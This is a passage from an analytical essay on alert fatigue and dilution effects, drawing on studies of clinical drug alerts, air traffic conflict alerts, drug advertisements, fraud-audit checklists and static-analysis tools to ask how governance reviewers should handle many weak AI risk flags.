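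Anthropic's test does not separate the effect of rarity from the effect of accumulation. Someone who has approved 50 harmless commands has had more time to get bored, but also has more evidence that dangerous ones are rare. The drop from 17% to 5% could come from either. To separate them, an experimenter would have to vary the share of dangerous commands while keeping the number of prompts the same.

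Reading a risk flag also differs from searching a picture, because the reviewer is told what the risk is and the hard part is deciding whether it matters for this system. Still, if only 1 in 18 flags is material, a reviewer could drift towards marking flags "Not applicable" in the same way, even when reading just ten a month.

### What a governance reviewer would see

In the earlier example, one rule produced 3,420 flags a year. A single reviewer who handled them all would see about 840 every 90 days, which is above the 720 alerts that marked the most exposed quarter of the Los Angeles visits. But the physicians in those visits saw their alerts while treating patients, whereas the reviewer's job is to read flags, so the threshold is weak evidence of where a reviewer's attention might start to fail.

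Applying the New York estimate to AI flags is even riskier. If each additional flag cut the chance of a response by 30%, someone who acted on 20% of single flags would act on 0.03% of the flags in a list of 19. But the clinicians the estimate is based on typically received about three reminders per visit, and their records don't show that the decline continues at the same rate up to 19.

The finding about repeats may be more useful, provided that "repeat" still means the same reminder for the same patient. The overfitting flag appearing on 180 different systems is like one reminder appearing for 180 patients, because each system could need a different answer. An annual reassessment that attaches the same flag to the refund assistant again is a closer match. If the retailer still rents its model, last year's dismissal is probably still right. If it has since started training its own, the reviewer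 should consider the flag properly, but it has the same name as before and appears beside a record of the reviewer's earlier dismissal.

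## Do weak warnings weaken the strong ones beside them?

Weak flags can also make a reviewer take strong ones less seriously, even strong ones the reviewer has never seen before. This may happen over months, as repeated false alarms lead the reviewer to doubt the tool and then its good flags too. It could also happen on the first list the reviewer reads, if the weak flags make the whole list look milder than its worst items. Laboratory studies of alarms deal with the gradual loss of trust, while the evidence for the effect within a single list comes from drug advertisements, lawsuits and fraud audits.

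### Acting on an alarm and trusting its silence

Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, distinguish two ways people act on their trust in an alarm. Compliance is the tendency to act on an alert, and reliance is the tendency to hold back when there is none. A reviewer complies with the prompt injection flag on the refund assistant by finding out what outsiders can send the assistant. The same reviewer relies on the tool by not looking for risks it hasn't flagged, such as the assistant inventing a refund policy.

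In theory, compliance and reliance should be affected by different errors. Compliance should depend on how often an alert is correct (its positive predictive value), which false alarms reduce. Reliance should depend on how often there is no problem when the tool is silent, which misses reduce. Users of a tool that raises many false alarms but never misses a problem should therefore be slow to act on its alerts and completely relaxed when it is quiet.

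Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students at the University of Illinois. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key if the gauge left its safe range. The gauge left this range in half of the 80 trials, which lasted 30 seconds each. One group had no alarm. The other three had spoken alarms: one perfect, one prone to false alarms and one prone to misses. The students with a faulty alarm knew which kind of mistake to expect.

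| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that set off the alarm, out of 40 | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| Safe trials that set off the alarm, out of 40 | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Students' ability to tell failures from safe trials (*d′*) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Seconds to report a failure after a true alarm | 0.91 (no alarm) | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |

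The false-alarm-prone device had error rates close to those of the generic prompt injection rule. The device caught every failure and sounded on 80% of safe trials, while the rule catches 90% of material risks and flags 80% of systems without one. But failures were ten times as common in the laboratory as material risks are in the prompt injection example, so 56% of the device's alarms were correct, compared with 5.6% of the rule's flags.

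Students with this device confirmed 93% of its true alarms and wrongly agreed with 35% of its false ones, which suggests that they were checking the gauge each time rather than ignoring the device. Checking slowed them down, and they made more mistakes than students with no alarm.

The false alarms also reduced reliance, contrary to the theory. This device never missed a failure, so the students could trust its silence. Yet during the silent periods they controlled the joystick worse than students with no alarm, probably because they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people conclude the device is unreliable in general. The constant interruptions might also explain the result.

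Each group had only eight students, and their task differed from a governance review. The students could check an alarm against the gauge within a couple of seconds, although reading the gauge took some mental arithmetic, and the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show whether they had been right. A reviewer needs minutes to check a flag and seldom finds out whether they were right. The distrust that slowed the students could therefore lead a reviewer to skip the check. Less reliance on the tool might even help in governance, since a reviewer who doubts it may look for risks it missed, although that would take time from other work.

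The students' alarms also all came from one source and concerned one kind of failure, so the experiment can't show whether poor overfitting flags would make a reviewer doubt a good flag about data protection. That doubt seems likely when both flags come from the same tool and look the same, but a reviewer could also learn which risk names to ignore.

### Responding as often as the alarm is right

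People often respond to alarms at about the rate the alarms have been true, a pattern that Bliss, Gilson and Deaton called probability matching in 1995. If three in four alarms are genuine, people respond to roughly three in four.

Responding to alarms in proportion to how often they are genuine leads to unnecessary mistakes if the person can't tell which ones are genuine, even though it seems fair-minded. Suppose 75% of alarms are genuine, and ignoring a genuine alarm is as bad as responding to a false one. Responding to every alarm would be right 75% of the time. Responding to three in four at random would be right only 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time.

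The loss is much larger for rare risks. A reviewer who acted on the generic rule's flags only as often as they had proved right, without checking any of them, would act on about 1 in 18 and catch two or three of the 45 material risks it flags. The same habit would catch about 12 of the 40 material risks flagged by the specific rule.

The students in Dixon and colleagues' study responded to about 67% of the alarms from the false-alarm-prone device, not far above the 56% that were true. But they chose well which alarms to respond to, because they could see the gauge. A response rate close to the share of true alarms can therefore come from careful checking or from nearly random choices.

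### What air traffic controllers could see for themselves

Air traffic controllers also deal with many false alarms. A conflict alert warns them that two aircraft may soon come too close together. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied the radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five facilities. For each one, they worked out whether the alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course, how quickly the controller responded and whether the aircraft lost their required separation.

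Although 47% of the alerts were false, the researchers found no sign that false alerts had taught air traffic controllers to disregard true ones. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore more true ones, respond to them more slowly or allow more losses of separation.

They did find that controllers often acted before the alert appeared. A controller watches the aircraft on radar and can see two of them converging, so the alert is a second check on something the controller can already see. Distrusting the alert does little harm if the controller has already turned one of the aircraft.

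This also makes the study a weak test of trust in the alerts. A prompt response may show only that the controller was watching the radar, and five facilities is a small sample for this kind of comparison. The study also supports few conclusions about places where false alerts are even more common. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en route centres were nuisances. Their estimate considered whether and when controllers responded, so it may count as nuisances some accurate alerts about problems controllers had already dealt with.

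The most extreme case is in *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024). Experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts that a West African system issued over 11 months and judged 313 of them false. Someone working there would see a true alert about once every five or six months.

A governance reviewer has the equivalent of a radar screen only if they can check the AI system itself, by reading test results and contracts or talking to its builders. With that access, they might notice before reading any flags that the refund assistant sends order histories to an outside supplier. A reviewer who has only the owner's form depends much more on the tool and has more to lose by distrusting it.

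### Three seconds of minor side effects

Weak warnings can also affect judgement without any history of false alarms. Uninformative details tend to make people's judgements less extreme, which psychologists call the "dilution effect". One explanation is that people average the pieces of evidence when they should add them up.

Suppose someone scores two serious side effects of a drug at 6 out of 7 for severity and two minor ones at 2. Including the minor effects raises the total from 12 to 16 but lowers the average from 6 to 4, so the drug looks worse if the scores are added and safer if they are averaged, even though the list of harms is longer.

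American drug advertisements are a good test because regulations require them to list minor side effects as well as serious ones. *The unintended consequences of argument dilution in direct-to-consumer drug advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) reports six experiments with 3,059 people in the United States. In the largest, participants heard either a real 78-second commercial for the depression drug Cymbalta or a 75-second version that left out nausea, dry mouth and constipation. Those who heard the full commercial rated the drug's side effects as slightly less severe.

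The other main experiments used printed material. Here are the results on a seven-point scale, where *d* is the difference in standard deviations:

| Drug and format | Participants compared | Serious effects only | Minor effects added | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cymbalta, audio commercial | 804 | 5.62 | 5.43 | 0.17 |
| Lunesta, print advertisement | 400 | 4.41 | 4.09 | 0.25 |
| Abilify, one-page fact box | 399 | 5.74 | 5.33 | 0.37 |
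| Concerta, advertisement text | 452 | 5.47 | 5.13 | 0.30 |
| Xylopinol, an invented sleeping drug | 400 | 5.85 | 5.52 | 0.33 |

The pooled effect was small but consistent, at 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.203 to 0.366). If you picked one person from each group at random, the one who had seen only the serious effects would give the higher severity rating about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the minor effects made no difference.

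Inattention does not explain the result. People who heard the full Cymbalta commercial remembered slightly more of the serious side effects than those who heard the shorter version (3.18 compared with 2.78), so a test of recall would have missed the problem. Among people who heard the shorter version, those who remembered more serious effects rated the drug as more dangerous, but remembering more of them made no significant difference to the rating among people who heard the full version.

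In the Xylopinol experiment, a third group read the full list with the serious effects in large red bold type and the minor ones in ordinary black. Their average rating was 5.84, almost the same as in the group that read only the serious effects. Sivanathan and Kakkar take this as evidence for averaging, because the emphasis should make readers give the serious effects more weight. In a separate test, the order of the minor and serious effects made no significant difference.

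The evidence that dilution also changes what people choose is weaker. The Cymbalta, Lunesta and Xylopinol experiments found no direct effect on how attractive the drug seemed to people. Sivanathan and Kakkar report an indirect effect, in which people who saw the full list gave lower severity ratings, and people who gave lower ratings tended to find the drug more attractive.

A governance reviewer can decide on each of the 19 risks separately, in which case there is no obvious reason why listing downtime would make inadequate data protection look milder. Dilution is a greater concern when someone must rate the system as a whole or decide whether to approve it. A manager who only skims the list before signing is in much the same position as someone listening to the commercial.

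Sivanathan and Kakkar tested members of the public, and the printed lists whose length they report had at most six side effects. If people simply average the risks, a longer list should dilute a serious one much more. A list with one risk scored at 6 and 18 scored at 2 would average 2.2. But this extrapolates from short lists, and a reviewer who knows the field may spot the one serious item at once.

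### Adding three unlikely lawsuits

Risks on a governance list, like side effects, differ in severity, but they also differ in likelihood. *Unintended Consequences of Lowering Disclosure Thresholds* (Fanning, 2011) tested the effect of adding unlikely risks. American accounting rules required companies to disclose a lawsuit if a material loss was at least "reasonably possible", and regulators were considering lowering the threshold to "more than remote".

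Fanning asked 150 people, most of them MBA students, to assess an imaginary drug company. Some read about one lawsuit in which a loss was reasonably possible. Others read about the same lawsuit and three more in which the chance of a loss was slightly more than remote. The participants then rated the chance of a material loss from the disclosed lawsuits from 0 to 10.

More lawsuits can't make a loss less likely. Suppose a company's main lawsuit has a 30% chance of causing a loss and three others each have an independent 5% chance. The chance of at least one loss is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.95³, or about 40%. But the average chance across the four lawsuits is only 11%, so someone who averaged would think the extra lawsuits had made the company safer.

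The result depended on the reader's financial interest:

| Reader's position | One likelier lawsuit | Three unlikely ones added | Same four, presented to play them down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considering the company, with no stake yet | 6.73 | 5.54 | 4.93 |
| Gains if the company does well | 4.92 | 4.95 | 4.75 |
| Gains if the company does badly | 7.18 | 7.43 | 4.76 |

Only the neutral readers rated the risk lower after the three unlikely lawsuits appeared. That comparison involved 37 people and used a one-sided test (*p* = 0.040), so it is modest evidence by itself, but the result is consistent with the much larger drug experiments.

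Governance reviewers are most like the neutral readers, since they are supposed to have no stake in whether the project goes ahead. The system's owner is more like an investor who gains if the company does well, and already has a reason to see the risks as small.

In the last column, the company noted how often firms in its industry face lawsuits and stressed how low the disclosure threshold was. It also removed each lawsuit's separate label and put the most likely one in the middle. The stated probabilities were the same, but even readers who stood to gain from bad news rated the risk far lower. The published version, *Unintended consequences of lowering disclosure thresholds* (Fanning, Agoglia and Piercey, 2015), describes this as a minimisation tactic that a low threshold makes plausible.

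In ServiceNow's printed example, inadequate data protection is eleventh in an unsorted list of 19 risks. ServiceNow presumably didn't mean to play it down, but an owner who wanted to could truthfully tell the reviewer that the tool attaches the same 19 risks to everything that uses personal data.

### Checklists in fraud audits

Auditors resemble governance reviewers more closely than investors or patients do. They read a file about an organisation and judge how worried to be, often using a standard list of warning signs. Like a risk library, the list is meant to stop a busy professional from overlooking something.

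Pincus published an early test of these "red-flag" questionnaires in 1989. Wood's *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect* reports that the questionnaire made no significant difference to auditors' risk ratings when the case involved no fraud. When there was fraud, auditors who used the questionnaire rated the risk lower than those who didn't. Pincus suggested that they may have considered fewer relevant facts. Alternatively, the questionnaire may have drawn their attention to a balance of good, neutral and bad signs, while unaided auditors concentrated on the bad ones.

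Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, gave 69 auditors a case based on a fraud that the US securities regulator had pursued. Auditors with a standard checklist again rated the risk lower than those without one. Auditors with a standard programme of audit procedures designed less effective tests for the fraud than those who designed theirs from scratch.

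A low rating matters only if it changes what the auditor does next, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Auditors who rated the risk higher did not plan better procedures, but they were more inclined to consult fraud specialists. A checklist that lowers ratings could therefore reduce the number of cases that reach a specialist.

Asare and Wright used only a fraudulent company, so their result could mean that the checklist made auditors less able to recognise fraud or just less suspicious of every company. Pincus's comparison is more informative because it includes cases with and without fraud. If the questionnaire lowered ratings only where there was fraud, its users became worse at telling the two kinds of case apart. In signal detection terms, they lost discrimination and did not just change their threshold.

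Wood's own experiment points to a more favourable conclusion about checklists, although she does not draw it. She recruited 140 audit seniors, with an average of 38 months' experience, from four large accounting firms to assess the fraud risk of an invented textbook publisher. About half first received a 19-item checklist, which included high dependence on debt and high turnover of senior managers, and ticked "yes" or "no" for each item as they read the case.

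Wood also varied the company and the file. In the high-risk version, managers' pay depended on aggressive sales targets and the chief executive's family held four of the seven board seats. Some files included only relevant facts, while others added irrelevant ones, such as a recycling project, a cut in local property taxes and the loss of one of 11 company holidays. Partners and managers had confirmed beforehand that these details had little or no bearing on fraud. The average ratings, from 0 to 9, were:

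| Company and file | With checklist | Without checklist |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, relevant facts only | 7.00 | 6.07 |
| High risk, irrelevant facts added | 6.50 | 6.60 |
| Low risk, relevant facts only | 5.58 | 5.61 |
| Low risk, irrelevant facts added | 4.82 | 5.37 |

Irrelevant facts lowered the ratings of checklist users by an average of 0.63 points and raised those of other auditors by 0.15 (one-sided *p* = 0.040 for the difference). Wood's explanation is that a checklist gives auditors a picture of a typical fraudulent company, and that they then treat anything that doesn't match it as a sign of innocence, even an irrelevant fact about a recycling project.

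She concludes that the checklist impaired judgement even when the fraud risk was high, which is a stronger claim than the table supports. With only relevant facts in the file, checklist users rated the high-risk company almost a point higher than other auditors did. With irrelevant facts added, the two groups gave nearly the same ratings. The irrelevant facts removed the checklist's advantage but did not turn it into a clear disadvantage.

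The checklist users' lower ratings for the low-risk company may even have been an improvement. Averaged over both kinds of file, they rated the high-risk company 1.55 points above the low-risk one, compared with 0.85 points for the other auditors. The groups are too small to rule out chance, but the difference doesn't support the idea that the checklist made its users worse at telling the companies apart. They took 26 minutes, only three more than the other auditors.

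Wood's experiment tests a different kind of padding from that in the drug advertisements, because her irrelevant material was in the evidence and the checklist stayed the same. The equivalent in governance would be an analyst with a list of standard risks reading an owner's form full of harmless details about the refund assistant. The experiment does not show what would happen if someone cut the list from 19 items to six.

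The auditors also had to look through the file themselves to complete the checklist, whereas governance software fills in the list from the owner's answers, so a reviewer can finish it without looking for anything. A good result for audit checklists might therefore not carry over to automatic flags.

Dilution among auditors also varies with experience and circumstances. Eilifsen et al. (2017), in *Mitigating the dilution effect in auditors' judgments using a frequency response mode*, describe an experiment by Hackenbrack in which auditors' fraud ratings became less extreme when irrelevant evidence was added to relevant evidence. Wood's unaided auditors showed no such effect. She cites other work in which partners and experienced managers resisted dilution while audit seniors did not, and in which time pressure reduced dilution. Giving reviewers more time may therefore not protect them from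 dilution, even if it helps them check each flag.

### Prompts that helped auditors

Some kinds of guidance do seem to help auditors find fraud. In *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, auditors identified more of the relevant fraud risks when they had to link the warning signs in a client's file, and any odd patterns in its accounts, to its managers' goals.

In research described by the University of Illinois, a prompt about signs of deception helped experienced auditors find fraud, but audit students given the same prompt did no better than chance. Peecher, one of the researchers, believes that auditors learn over time not to "cry wolf" because suspecting a client can hurt their reputation and brings few rewards. If so, experienced auditors may need encouragement to raise suspicions they can already form.

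However, structured brainstorming technology can reduce auditors' performance, according to the American Accounting Association's *Recent Research on the Identification, Assessment, and Response to Fraud Risks*, which summarizes a review of studies from 2017 to 2023.

Unlike a checklist, the prompt about managers' goals makes the auditor connect a warning sign to the case. For the refund assistant, a comparable question would be how a dishonest customer could profit from the assistant's access to order histories. To answer, the reviewer has to work out who could send what to the system and what they would gain, whereas they can mark "Adversarial Attacks" as "Not applicable" without thinking about customers.

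## What happened where alerts were cut, ranked or moved?

In the sleeping-drug experiment, printing the serious side effects in large red type stopped the minor ones from diluting them. Some hospitals use a stronger version of this for drug alerts, called tiering, in which alerts are sorted by severity and each level is presented differently. A typical scheme blocks the order for the most dangerous drug combinations, interrupts the doctor and asks for a reason at the next level, and shows the mildest alerts as a note that needs no reply. Other organisations have removed weak alerts or moved them to a better moment, and a few have measured the results.

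### Drug alerts with and without tiers

Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two academic hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. One tiered its alerts and the other did not. The team went through a year of logs, from February 2004 to February 2005:

| | Tiered hospital | Untiered hospital |
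|---|---|---|
| Interaction alerts | 31,876 | 39,474 |
| Accepted, all levels | 29% | 10% |
| Accepted, most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Accepted, moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

The tiered hospital's software blocked those orders and doctors could not override it, so the 100% doesn't measure attention. The moderately severe alerts are the better comparison because doctors at both hospitals could dismiss them. Doctors at the tiered hospital accepted nearly three times as many of these.

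Doctors at the untiered hospital accepted 34% of severe alerts and 10% of moderate ones, so they could evidently tell them apart to some extent. But they still overrode about two-thirds of the most severe alerts.

The two hospitals differ in more than their software, and doctors weren't randomly assigned to them. Doctors at the tiered hospital also had fewer alerts interrupting them, which a slide on the same comparison, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, suggests as another explanation for their higher acceptance of moderate alerts. The comparison can't separate the effect of ranking alerts from the effect of showing fewer.

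### A hospital that lost its tiers

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston went in the opposite direction on 31 May 2015, when it replaced its home-made outpatient software with a commercial system. The old software had three alert tiers and a short list of drug interactions that the hospital's own pharmacists and doctors had chosen. The new system had a much longer list. Every interaction alert now interrupted the doctor, and the levels differed only in colour, icon and label. Nine months later the hospital switched off the least severe alerts.

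| Period | Interrupting interaction alerts | Most severe accepted | Medium severity accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, last six months | 2 per 100 orders | 100% (blocked) | 29.3% |
| New system, first six months | 11 per 100 orders | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| Six months before the mildest alerts went | – | 9.1% | 6.9% |
| Six months after | Half as many as before | 12.7% | 9.2% |

Some of the extra overrides in 2015 were probably right, because the longer list included more trivial interactions. But doctors also accepted a smaller share of alerts about the same pairs of drugs. For the antibiotic ciprofloxacin with the blood thinner warfarin, acceptance fell from 31.7% to 17.9%.

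The last two rows are a cleaner test of whether weak alerts reduce acceptance of strong ones, since they compare alerts of the same severity before and after the weak ones were removed. Acceptance rose, which is evidence for alert fatigue, but the gain was small. Halving the number of interaction alerts raised acceptance of medium alerts only from 6.9% to 9.2%, compared with 29.3% under the old system. Doctors still received allergy, dose and other warnings, though, so the total fell only from about 35 to 28 alerts per 100 orders. It's also possible that doctors who have stopped trusting a system don't start again just because it sends fewer alerts.

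This result makes the Baltimore hospital's figures easier to interpret. After the hospital switched off its intermediate interaction alerts, staff accepted 3.9% of the remaining ones, compared with 2.1% of all interaction alerts before. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* reports that the earlier records didn't distinguish severe alerts from intermediate ones, so staff may have been accepting severe alerts just as often before the change.

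The figures for orders with a single alert show how that could happen. Staff accepted 398 of 19,217 interaction alerts (2.1%) before the change and 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) after it. If they had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts, and severe alerts were about as common in both periods, then they had accepted 223 of the 14,756 alerts that disappeared, or 1.5%. Removing those alerts would raise the overall rate from 2.1% to 3.9% without anyone paying more attention.

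### Warnings that arrive while the work is still open

The Boston hospital's new software also moved alerts to later in the prescribing process. The old system showed each alert as soon as the doctor chose a drug, and required a separate answer to each. The new one showed alerts only when the doctor was ready to sign, and it could show several together, which the doctor could dismiss with a single click. By then the doctor had finished the prescription and had more work to undo.

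Software engineering has a clearer example of the effect of timing. Static analysers are programs that check code for likely bugs without running it. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019), by Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, describes two ways of using one called Infer. The team first ran it overnight on the whole Android codebase and assigned 20 to 30 of the problems it found to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. Developers fixed almost none. The team then had Infer comment on each new change while colleagues were reviewing it, and developers fixed more than 70% of what it reported. The analysis and its rate of false alarms were the same in both cases.

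Distefano and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. A developer whose change is under review still has the code in mind, whereas someone who receives an overnight report has to stop other work and remember how old code was meant to function. A warning raised during review also goes to the person who just wrote the code, so it is clear who should deal with it.

The comparison wasn't controlled, and the first batch was small. The overnight reports also covered old code already in use, so developers may reasonably have thought those bugs less urgent. Still, the rise from nearly zero to 70% is much larger than anything the hospitals achieved by removing alerts.

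Google also shows warnings during code review, with a "Not useful" button beside each one. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018), by Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, defines an "effective false positive" as a warning that the developer sees and does nothing about, even if it is technically correct. If the rate of "Not useful" clicks for a check goes above 10%, the paper explains, the team running the platform disables the check until its author improves it. The author of a poor check therefore has to do the extra work. Takáts's reporting fee was meant to put the same kind of pressure on banks.

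By that standard, hospitals would have to switch off most of the drug alerts in the studies so far. But Google's rule relies on developers recognizing useless warnings, which is often easy because they can confirm many programming mistakes by looking at the line of code. The rule would work badly for dangers that users tend to underestimate, such as the kidney risks in one outpatient study, where clinicians were usually wrong to override the alerts.

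### The alert that was hard to refuse

If people ignore a serious alert, an organisation can make it harder to dismiss. Two academic medical centres in Philadelphia tested this in a randomised trial that began in August 2006. The alert warned against combining warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. The researchers divided 1,981 clinicians into two groups. One got a "nearly hard stop" that made it difficult to go ahead with the second drug, and the other kept the usual arrangements.

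Clinicians gave the desired response, not reordering the drug within ten minutes, after 111 of 194 alerts with the near-block (57.2%) and 20 of 148 without it (13.5%). The near-block was far more effective at changing what doctors order than switching off other alerts.

According to Penn Medicine, the university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the near-block group had treatment delayed when they needed it. The antibiotic was delayed for two of them and warfarin for the other two. None of the four came to harm.

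At the other group's rate, clinicians would have changed course after about 26 of the 194 alerts, so the near-block led them to change about 85 more orders. Four of those changes caused delays, or about one in 21. Whether the extra changes were worth the delays depends on how many bleeds they prevented, which the trial could hardly have measured with so few patients. Its main measure couldn't show this either, because it would have counted a doctor giving up on a drug the patient needed as a success.

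The trial is a reason for caution about the 100% compliance in Paterno and colleagues' comparison. A block produces perfect compliance whether or not the alert is right about the patient. A block is safest where there is almost never a good reason to proceed, and even warfarin with this antibiotic, a well-known dangerous pair, had exceptions.

### Volunteers, trophies and one very busy alert

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville asked the people who received its alerts to help reduce them. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes the programme, called Clickbusters. The hospital had 419 alerts that suggested or questioned an action. Together they appeared 488,425 times a week, and staff accepted them 1.5% of the time.

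The organisers first scored each group of related alerts by how much trouble it caused, adding its weekly total to ten times the number of interruptions that staff had overridden. Alerts about flu vaccines, for example, appeared 39,740 times, with 6,681 overridden interruptions, for a score of 106,550. Volunteers then chose alerts and took each one through ten steps:

1. Review how the alert works and when it appears.
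2. Look at how often people accept it.
3. Find out who built it, and why.
4. See it as a user would, by checking cases where people dismissed it and asking those who receive it most.
5. Check the medical evidence.
6. Decide whether to keep it, and if so how to improve it.
7. Discuss the change with the clinical and technical staff responsible.
8. Make the change in a copy of the system.
9. Test and release it.
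10. Measure the result and share it.

Volunteers earned points for each stage, and the winners received a "golden mouse" trophy and gift cards. In two rounds during 2020, 24 people reviewed 84 alerts. They changed 42, switched off 10 and left 32 as they were. Alerts appeared 71,227 fewer times a week, a drop of about 15%, after adjustment for changes in the alerts that nobody had touched.

One chronic-care alert that a primary care doctor identified as unnecessary accounted for 40,813 of those appearances, more than half of the reduction. The other 83 reviews removed about 30,000, or 6% of the original total. An organisation could therefore get much of the benefit by dealing with its worst few alerts first.

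The 15% reduction that McCoy and colleagues report covers all alerts, and only about 9% of the original alerts interrupted anyone, so it does not show how much interruptions fell. They did not measure whether staff read the remaining alerts more carefully or whether patients did better. The programme's leaders spent about 120 hours setting it up, and participants spent from two hours to more than 20.

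Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) found a similar concentration at the Mayo Clinic. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, they examined about 1,500 interrupting alerts in the clinic's hospitals from January to June 2023, excluding those about drug interactions and allergies. Eleven of them produced nearly half of all overrides. The team plotted each alert's numbers over time and showed the results to a panel of more than 30 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and technical staff, who could discuss all the worst alerts in one session.

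Eight of the eleven alerts had performed poorly all along. One prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment, and they took no action 98% of the 141,431 times it appeared. The panel traced the problem to the alert firing whenever a diagnosis such as depression was anywhere on the patient's long-term problem list, even if the patient had come in for something else.

The other three had suddenly become worse. One alert told staff when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection. Its numbers rose sharply in April 2023, when the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, and it eventually made up almost 10% of all overrides. Nobody had changed the alert, and its logic had no errors. It went to bedside nurses, who felt monitoring infection control was not their job. The team recommended sending it silently to infection control staff instead.

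Some bad alerts are hard to remove. The panel attributed four of the eight persistently bad alerts to regulatory or accreditation requirements, including one on discharge planning and one on blood transfusion records. Al Wahsh and colleagues describe how to find and diagnose a faulty alert but give no figures for what happened after the corrections.

### Did patients get better care?

The best evidence on patients comes from nine Dutch intensive care units. A national panel of intensive care doctors and hospital pharmacists decided which drug interactions mattered in such units, where staff watch patients continuously and can accept some risks that would be unwise on an ordinary ward. The software then showed alerts only for the interactions the panel had chosen.

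The trial used a stepped-wedge design. All nine units began under their existing arrangements, then switched to the new alerts one after another in random order, so researchers could compare units that had switched with units still waiting. Among the trial's 9,887 patients, those treated under the new alerts received 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%), after adjustment for differences between units and patients.

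Patients also spent less time in intensive care, and staff monitored them better when a risky drug combination was unavoidable, according to Medical Xpress' *Study shows a computerized decision support system reduces high-risk drug combinations* (2024). Ameen Abu-Hanna, who led the study, credits "fewer and more relevant alerts".

Only some of the units got fewer alerts. The trial's protocol, *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019), shows that four of the nine units had no interaction alerts before the trial, so the new system gave them more. Every unit also received training and two reports comparing its use of risky drug combinations with that of the other units. The trial is good evidence for introducing a short, carefully chosen list with some training, but it doesn't isolate the effect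 of deleting alerts from a long one.

Evidence of this quality is scarce, even for alerts in general. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies. Prescribing improved in 58 of them. Only 10 or 11 measured patient outcomes (the review gives both numbers), and seven of those found a benefit, including the Dutch trial. Most of the 69 studies failed the review's quality checks. For example, only 12 of the 56 non-randomised studies accounted for seasonal changes.

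### The true alerts that go with the false ones

Bell and colleagues' review also supports the main objection to cutting alerts. If alerts usually improve prescribing, removing them could make it worse, even if prescribers accept few of them.

Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, surveyed doctors and dentists at Gunma University Hospital in Japan, and a quarter replied. Among respondents who prescribed, 81% thought there were too many alerts and 55% said they sometimes dismissed one without reading it. The hospital then removed two alerts that it considered unimportant for safety, which together had interrupted doctors about 13,000 times a month. One announced that a drug was classed as "powerful". The other appeared when a prescription included seven or more drugs, because the government pays hospitals less for such prescriptions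 to discourage overprescribing.

The researchers compared the 12 months before the removal with the 12 months after. The share of prescriptions for powerful drugs did not jump, and began to decline slightly. But the share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point, a small but statistically significant change (*p* = 0.0096). The paper's abstract nevertheless reports no significant change in prescribing. This alert seems to have been influencing doctors, even though they had ranked it the second most annoying.

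Takizawa and colleagues observed no harm to patients from the change. This is reassuring but weak evidence, since extra drugs can cause harm slowly and in ways that are hard to trace. The dates are also puzzling, because the graphs mark the removal at January 2022 but the survey that led to it took place that February. If the graphs mark the removal in the wrong month, the error could blur or distort a change this small.

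The earlier calculation suggests that staff at the Baltimore hospital had been cancelling about 223 orders in five months because of the alerts it switched off. Some of those cancellations may have protected patients and others may have been mistakes. The hospital did not measure drug injuries, so its data can't show which. Even an overridden alert might have helped by prompting a doctor to watch the patient more closely.

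Removing the alerts that sound least serious is not necessarily safe either. The Baltimore paper cites a study of drugs that disturb the heart's rhythm, in which limiting alerts to the most obviously risky drugs would have identified fewer than half of the patients at risk of a dangerous arrhythmia. The remaining alerts would have been right no more often than before. In another study it cites, an alert's official severity was unrelated to how many doctors thought the hospital could safely turn it off.

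Hospitals also say they keep alerts because they fear being sued, but the Baltimore team knew of no lawsuit against a hospital for switching one off.

### 275 alarms in eleven minutes

Factories and refineries faced the same choice after a serious accident. On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A valve closed while the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up behind it. About five hours later a pipe failed and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded. An investigation by the UK's Health and Safety Executive, published in 1997, found that in the last 11 minutes before the explosion the two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds.

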